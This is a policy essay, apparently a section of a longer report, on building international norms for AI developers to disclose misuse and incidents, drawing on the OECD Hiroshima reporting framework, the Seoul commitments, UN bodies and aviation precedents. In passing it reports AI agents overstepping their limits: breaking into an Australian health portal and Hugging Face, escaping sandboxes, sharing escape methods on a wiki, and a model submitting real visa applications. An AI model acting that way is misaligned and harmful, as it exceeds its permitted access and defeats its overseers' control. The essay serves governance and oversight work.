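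In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships between market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

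Sovereignty is a serious objection to an international body that could decide which models a company may release. Americans could not vote such a body out, and its mistakes would be hard to correct. Sovereignty is a much weaker objection to a norm of reporting incidents, because each country would keep its own laws and courts and could withdraw at any time. Countries also lose some control over their own affairs without a norm. Australia, for example, never agreed to let an American company's agent into its health portal.

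Another objection is that honest countries will follow the norm while their rivals cheat. Trump argues that regulation could let China overtake the United States. The two governments don't trust each other. Washington accuses Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and Beijing accuses Washington of trying to build a monopoly.

How much a country gains by breaking a norm depends on the norm. If every country agreed to stop training larger models, one that secretly continued might gain a decisive lead, so no country should accept such an agreement without reliable ways to check compliance. If countries agreed to report break-ins by AI agents, one that hid a break-in would avoid some embarrassment and paperwork. It might also be caught, because victims can notice intrusions and outsiders sometimes find the evidence, as they did with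 the German wiki. A report that described an unrepaired weakness in detail could help a rival, but a first notice doesn't need to include that detail.

Confidence is harder to build when one side also wants to hold the other back. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Someone who thinks an American lead makes the world safer can consistently hold both of Amodei's views. But Chinese officials have reason to doubt an offer of cooperation that comes with a plan to weaken them. Keeping incident reporting separate from chip controls would at least remove one reason for doubt.

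### Who gets to write the norms

A few rich countries and companies could easily write norms that suit themselves. The industry already has the staff, the data and the draft standards, and Microsoft wants governments to build on these. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies in his UN speech in September, and warned against developing technologies without rules, transparency or ethical limits. China is also seeking influence and formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

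Poorer countries have a lot at stake, since the misuse developers have reported includes surveillance in Mali, a political campaign in Kenya and propaganda in the Central African Republic. These countries should help choose the definitions and should receive warnings directly. Less powerful countries can also start norms. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to give women the vote, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later.

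Even with broader participation, a government does not always represent the victims of misuse. A norm that required developers to inform the government of the affected country would have sent Anthropic's findings about Mali to the state whose intelligence service had ordered the platform. When the government is the likely abuser, developers should be free to warn the public, journalists or human rights groups instead. Many governments will dislike this exception, but without it the norm would fail people whose own government is misusing AI against them.

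### The American preference for voluntary commitments at home

The US administration prefers domestic self-regulation, and the White House Accord is its main example. Basu describes the accord as one page long and deliberately light-touch. A voluntary promise is quick to make and easy to revise, and it avoids years of negotiation with governments that may not be sincere. These advantages matter while nobody knows which safeguards work best.

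Domestic promises can also grow into international norms, as the demand for women's suffrage did. But the accord does not bind Chinese or European developers, so it does not cover users who switch to foreign models. An American company that wants its competitors to face the same costs has a commercial reason to want broader norms.

China officially favours wider rules. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month earlier, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel, while welcoming direct talks with Washington (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). This sounds more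 cooperative than Trump's speech, but China can support rules in general without committing to any specific one. It might resist rules against using AI to monitor dissidents, since Anthropic has reported that Chinese police units used Claude for this purpose.

The American position is also less absolute than the speech suggests. The administration rejects global control, but it evidently accepts that rivals can share a norm. In November, Bessent proposed that the US and China share testing methods and alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi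 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

That norm is still vague. Bessent described it in one sentence as covering "any military decisions" and in another as covering only major operations. The Chinese state news agency did not mention a military agreement in its account of the meeting, and reported only that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Neither country could easily accuse the other of breaking an agreement this loose. A norm about misuse would need a published text that both governments accept, and that text would have to define a reportable incident and set a deadline.

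## International arrangements that exist

No international arrangement requires AI developers to disclose particular cases of misuse, but several encourage them to describe how they look for it. The most detailed is a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

At their 2023 summit in Hiroshima, the leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, began a joint effort on advanced AI that produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers. In February 2025, the OECD launched a framework through which companies report publicly on how they follow the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) states that 57 countries have joined a group supporting the process.

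Companies face no penalty for refusing to take part. Under the first version's rules, the OECD accepted only organisations based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so the rules excluded developers based there, including the makers of some of the most popular open-weight models.

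The first version had 39 questions, and companies answered them in as much or as little detail as they liked. In May 2026 the OECD replaced it with a shorter version. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many with boxes to tick, and labels each one for the companies it suits: those that train models, those that build products on them, or those that use the products. Six questions bear on misuse:

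- Question 2 covers how a company finds vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse before and after release. The boxes range from testing by outsiders to automated monitoring.
- Question 3 covers whether it receives or shares reports of risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and which of 12 groups, from regulators to the media, can use its reporting channels.
- Question 4 covers rewards and legal protection for people who report problems.
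- Question 12 covers how it investigates and fixes vulnerabilities.
- Question 13 covers how it responds to incidents and misuse after release, for example by analysing causes or interrupting an AI agent.
- Question 23 covers whether it keeps records of how it dealt with incidents.

All six cover a company's procedures, and none requires the company to disclose the results. A developer that banned 50 accounts for surveillance last year and one that banned 50,000 can both simply report that they monitor for misuse after release.

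The new version is also slightly weaker on misuse. In its first questionnaire, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the OECD asked how companies share information about "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks, and misuse" with others. The new question about sharing leaves out misuse, though a developer can still treat it as a kind of risk and describe how it shares such cases. The omission was probably an accident of shortening the form and would be easy to correct.

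### Who has answered, and what they reported

By November 19, 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports under version 2.0. The submitters included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere, as well as RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea. Nine of the first 31 reports came from France and seven from Japan. Meta, xAI and Chinese companies were not named among the submitters. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to report, according to the OECD (2026). They included Mistral AI, the leading French developer, but the OECD had not published a report from it.

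The readers are mainly business customers, researchers, officials and other companies. They have to take the reports on trust, because the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them. The OECD also forbids companies to include confidential information. That makes sense for a public website, but it prevents companies from using the framework to warn other developers about an attacker who is still active. Companies report only about once a year, which is also far too slow for a warning.

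Bogen and colleagues studied the 24 reports that companies had submitted by late 2025. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages, and most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates, and most did not distinguish current practices from plans. The companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave the least detail and linked to their own documents instead. For example, Anthropic (2025) answered the question about identifying misuse by referring readers to its Transparency Hub, which it can edit at any time.

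The tick boxes in version 2.0 partly solve this problem. *Inside AI risk management*, the OECD's first analysis of the new reports, appeared on November 23, 2026 and covered 31 reports from June to September, compared with 25 in the whole of 2025. Its main finding about the format is that readers can now count how many organisations report a practice and then read how each one carries it out. Nobody could count this reliably from the old free-text answers.

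Russo and Choi (2026) did one of these counts a week later in *Governing agentic AI*. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks from agents, and eight assessed the whole system around the model, including the tools and data it can reach. One of those eight has fewer than ten employees, so being small is not a good reason to skip this work.

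Six organisations with agents therefore reported no specific way of identifying their risks, in a year when agents broke into several companies. The other 20 may not be much safer. Another question has boxes for isolated test environments and for cutting off outside network access, and a developer whose agents have escaped from such an environment could still truthfully tick both.

The OECD could make the framework much more informative by asking companies that train models for three numbers: how many accounts they banned for each kind of misuse, how many incidents they reported to an authority, and how long they usually took to tell the people affected. Bogen and colleagues also recommend more quantitative measures, but warn that demanding too much detail would discourage small companies. The OECD could avoid this by using the labels already in version 2.0, which would let a school that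 only uses a chatbot skip the new questions.

The extra work would be modest for companies that already follow European rules. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 touch on requirements in the EU's AI Act or its code of practice, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, align at least partly. Much of what a developer gives the European authorities is confidential, so a Hiroshima report can also make some of that information public.

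### What became of the Seoul promises

Governments had already sought public promises from developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They promised to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Later signatories brought the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

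The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, and to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. They could withhold anything that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, and each company decided for itself what this exception covered. They agreed to encourage outsiders to look for flaws and report them, but did not promise to publish cases of misuse.

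Companies have a mixed record of keeping these promises. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies, or 60% of the signatories. xAI had published only a draft, which it said it would revise within three months, but it missed that deadline too. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, concluded that companies had fallen short. The British and South Korean governments had no power to penalise them.

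Only three of the companies that made the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework before the summit. Ten months later 12 had, which was a real achievement for a voluntary promise. California later made these frameworks compulsory for large developers, and the Seoul commitments probably made that easier, because most of the companies affected already had one by then. But many of the frameworks are vague about what a company will do, and outsiders often can't tell whether it has kept its word.

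### The United Nations and the New Delhi summit

The UN has two new bodies for AI, and neither collects reports from developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research for governments. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it (UN, 2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all 193 member states can discuss policy with companies and researchers.

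The panel published its preliminary report in time for the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. It warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The panel's members serve independently of governments and companies, which makes the warning more credible. But they can't demand a developer's records, so they depend largely on what developers decide to publish about misuse.

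CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. The recurring themes were gaps between rich and poor countries, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. These are reasonable priorities for countries with little AI industry, but the meeting created no duty to disclose misuse and no penalty for failing to disclose it. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University. Its organisers could usefully put incident reporting on the agenda, because countries such as Mali and Kenya are not in the G7.

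India hosted the latest in the series of AI summits in New Delhi in February 2026. The companies that signed its Frontier AI Impact Commitments promised to publish anonymous statistics on how people use AI, to help economists understand its effects on jobs and industries. They also promised to test how well their models work in a selection of languages and cultures. The OECD has included both promises in its new questionnaire, and asks companies whether they publish usage figures by occupation, sector and country.

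Nobody asked for the same figures on misuse, which was a missed opportunity. A developer that can count the people in a country who use its model for accounting can probably also count the accounts it has banned there for fraud. The second promise also has some value for safety, because safeguards that work well in English may fail in other languages.

### Government institutes and talks between rivals

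The Seoul summit also led to agreements between governments, as Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) describes. One result was a network of public institutes that test AI models. It began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and put more emphasis on measurement.

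The institutes develop shared methods and run tests together. Developers decide whether to give them access, and an institute that is refused can do little unless national law gives it some power to act. The network is still valuable because its staff can read confidential results that a company would not put in a Hiroshima report. They could also compare safeguards across several companies' models using the same attacks. But they mostly test what a model might do, and they have no routine way of learning how people have used it.

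American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries' recent understanding on military decisions appears to extend the same idea. The American proposal that they alert each other to serious AI incidents would matter more for misuse. Neither government has published a description of what an alert would contain, and no developer has to supply information for one.

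An alert system could work even between governments that distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line for emergencies in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept it through the rest of the Cold War. It helped that each side could use the line without revealing how its weapons worked. A first notice about an AI incident could likewise leave out how the AI system works.

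### The UN norm on reporting software flaws

The closest precedent for a norm on disclosing AI weaknesses dates from 2015. Experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should encourage the responsible reporting of computer vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. The UN General Assembly then called on all its members to be guided by the experts' report.

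The norm applies to governments and does not directly require software companies to disclose anything. Governments can follow it by naming an office to receive reports, protecting researchers from prosecution, and telling vendors about flaws that government agencies find. A second group of experts suggested measures like these in 2021. States can choose to report their progress to the UN, but nobody inspects them, and a state that ignores the norm faces at most some criticism.

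Evidence on compliance is patchy and not very encouraging. In 2022, seven years after the agreement, the EU's cybersecurity agency found that only four of the 27 member countries had a national policy on coordinated disclosure. The EU then passed a directive requiring all of them to adopt one by October 2024. Some would no doubt have done so anyway, but the directive added a deadline that the norm lacked.

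Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry passes this information to other bodies, including Chinese intelligence. China can say that it encourages reporting, in line with the norm, even if its spies learn about a flaw before most users can fix it. The United States also keeps some of the flaws it discovers for its own use.

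The 2015 norm is too vague to rule out either practice, because the experts didn't specify who should receive a report or what the recipient may do with it. If a norm on AI weaknesses left the same gap, it could end up supplying intelligence agencies with jailbreaks. It should therefore require the recipient to pass a weakness on to the affected developers within a fixed time and not to use it in the meantime.

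The norm has had some value as a reference point, since rival governments accepted it and diplomats can cite it when they ask another country to stop prosecuting researchers. But coordinated disclosure had been spreading among software companies for many years before 2015, so the UN probably deserves little of the credit for progress since then.

### What aviation shares across borders

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

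The United States created a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Other countries have since built similar systems, and their operators exchange warnings.

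Governments handle plane crashes under an international treaty, the Chicago Convention, which has 193 parties. Its rules define an accident by deaths, serious injuries and damage to the aircraft. They also cover a "serious incident", defined as one with a high probability of an accident, so a near-collision between two airliners counts even if nobody is hurt. The country where either happens must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. Each of those countries may send a representative to the investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent another accident.

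AI lacks an equivalent for three parts of this system. The first is a common definition of an incident. The OECD has proposed one that covers events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of human rights (ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025)). The OECD also defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, which would probably cover the escape methods that OpenAI's agents shared on a German wiki. But these definitions leave each country free to decide which events to cover, as The Living Library notes. California and the EU have set very different thresholds.

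AI developers also lack protection for what they report, although Microsoft has proposed it for reports of near misses. As in aviation, developers could send these reports to a body that neither regulates nor sues them. The protection should not cover serious harm, just as aviation's does not cover accidents.

AI also lacks investigators with legal powers like those of air accident investigators in the United States, who can order a company to hand over its records. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI agreed, and only on OpenAI's terms. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and European rules don't require an independent investigation.

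The comparison with crash investigations has limits. Misuse can be hidden more easily than a crash, which is almost impossible to hide, because a developer may be the only one who knows that its model helped someone build a surveillance system. People who misuse AI would also study a detailed account of how someone beat a safeguard, whereas hardly anyone reads an accident report to learn how to cause a crash. Investigators would therefore need to write a full confidential report for developers and a shorter one for the public.

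Even in aviation, the rules work badly when the government leading the investigation is responsible for the crash. Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Because the crash happened in Iran, Iranian officials led the investigation, and Canada and Ukraine both rejected their account as inadequate. An AI norm that relied on the government of the affected country would fail in the same way in a case like Mali's.

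### The parts of a minimal norm

A minimal norm on disclosing misuse needs agreed definitions, deadlines, recipients, protection for those who report, and a way to verify their reports. Most of these exist in draft or in national law, but no international arrangement combines them.

Deciding who should receive incident reports is perhaps the easiest problem to solve. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how, in 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US visa form found the real one online and submitted 20 incomplete applications. Anthropic reported this to the US government. The White House's AI task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for doing so. American companies should soon know whom to contact in their own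 government. If the form had belonged to Kenya's government, Anthropic would have had to find a contact there by itself, as OpenAI had to do in Australia.

Each country could name one office that receives AI incident reports at any hour, and publish its address. The EU has planned a more ambitious system for software flaws, a single platform that sends a manufacturer's report to its national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time. According to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), the platform was still not working in late June 2026, less than three months before the duty to report began. Governments could have a list of contacts ready within weeks, though it would be less elegant than a shared platform.

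Verification will be much harder, because it requires companies and governments to show outsiders records they would rather keep private. Governments could start with the other four parts and have the existing network of institutes check a small sample of reports each year. China would probably want its own experts involved before it accepted the results.

| Part of the norm | Closest existing arrangement | What is missing |
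|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | The OECD's definitions of an AI incident and a hazard | Governments that use them in their laws, and shared categories of misuse |
| Deadlines | Only the EU's code and American state laws, with deadlines that are normally between two and 15 days | Any worldwide deadline, including one for telling victims in other countries |
| Recipients | The OECD's website for yearly public reports, and separate offices in the EU and some American states | A named contact in every country, and another route when the government is the likely abuser |
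| Protection for reporters | The 2015 UN norm and its later guidance for people who find software flaws, and some national laws for employees | Protection that holds across borders, and a neutral body to receive near misses |
| Verification | The network of government institutes, which tests models when developers allow it | Anyone with a right to inspect a developer's records on misuse in more than one country |
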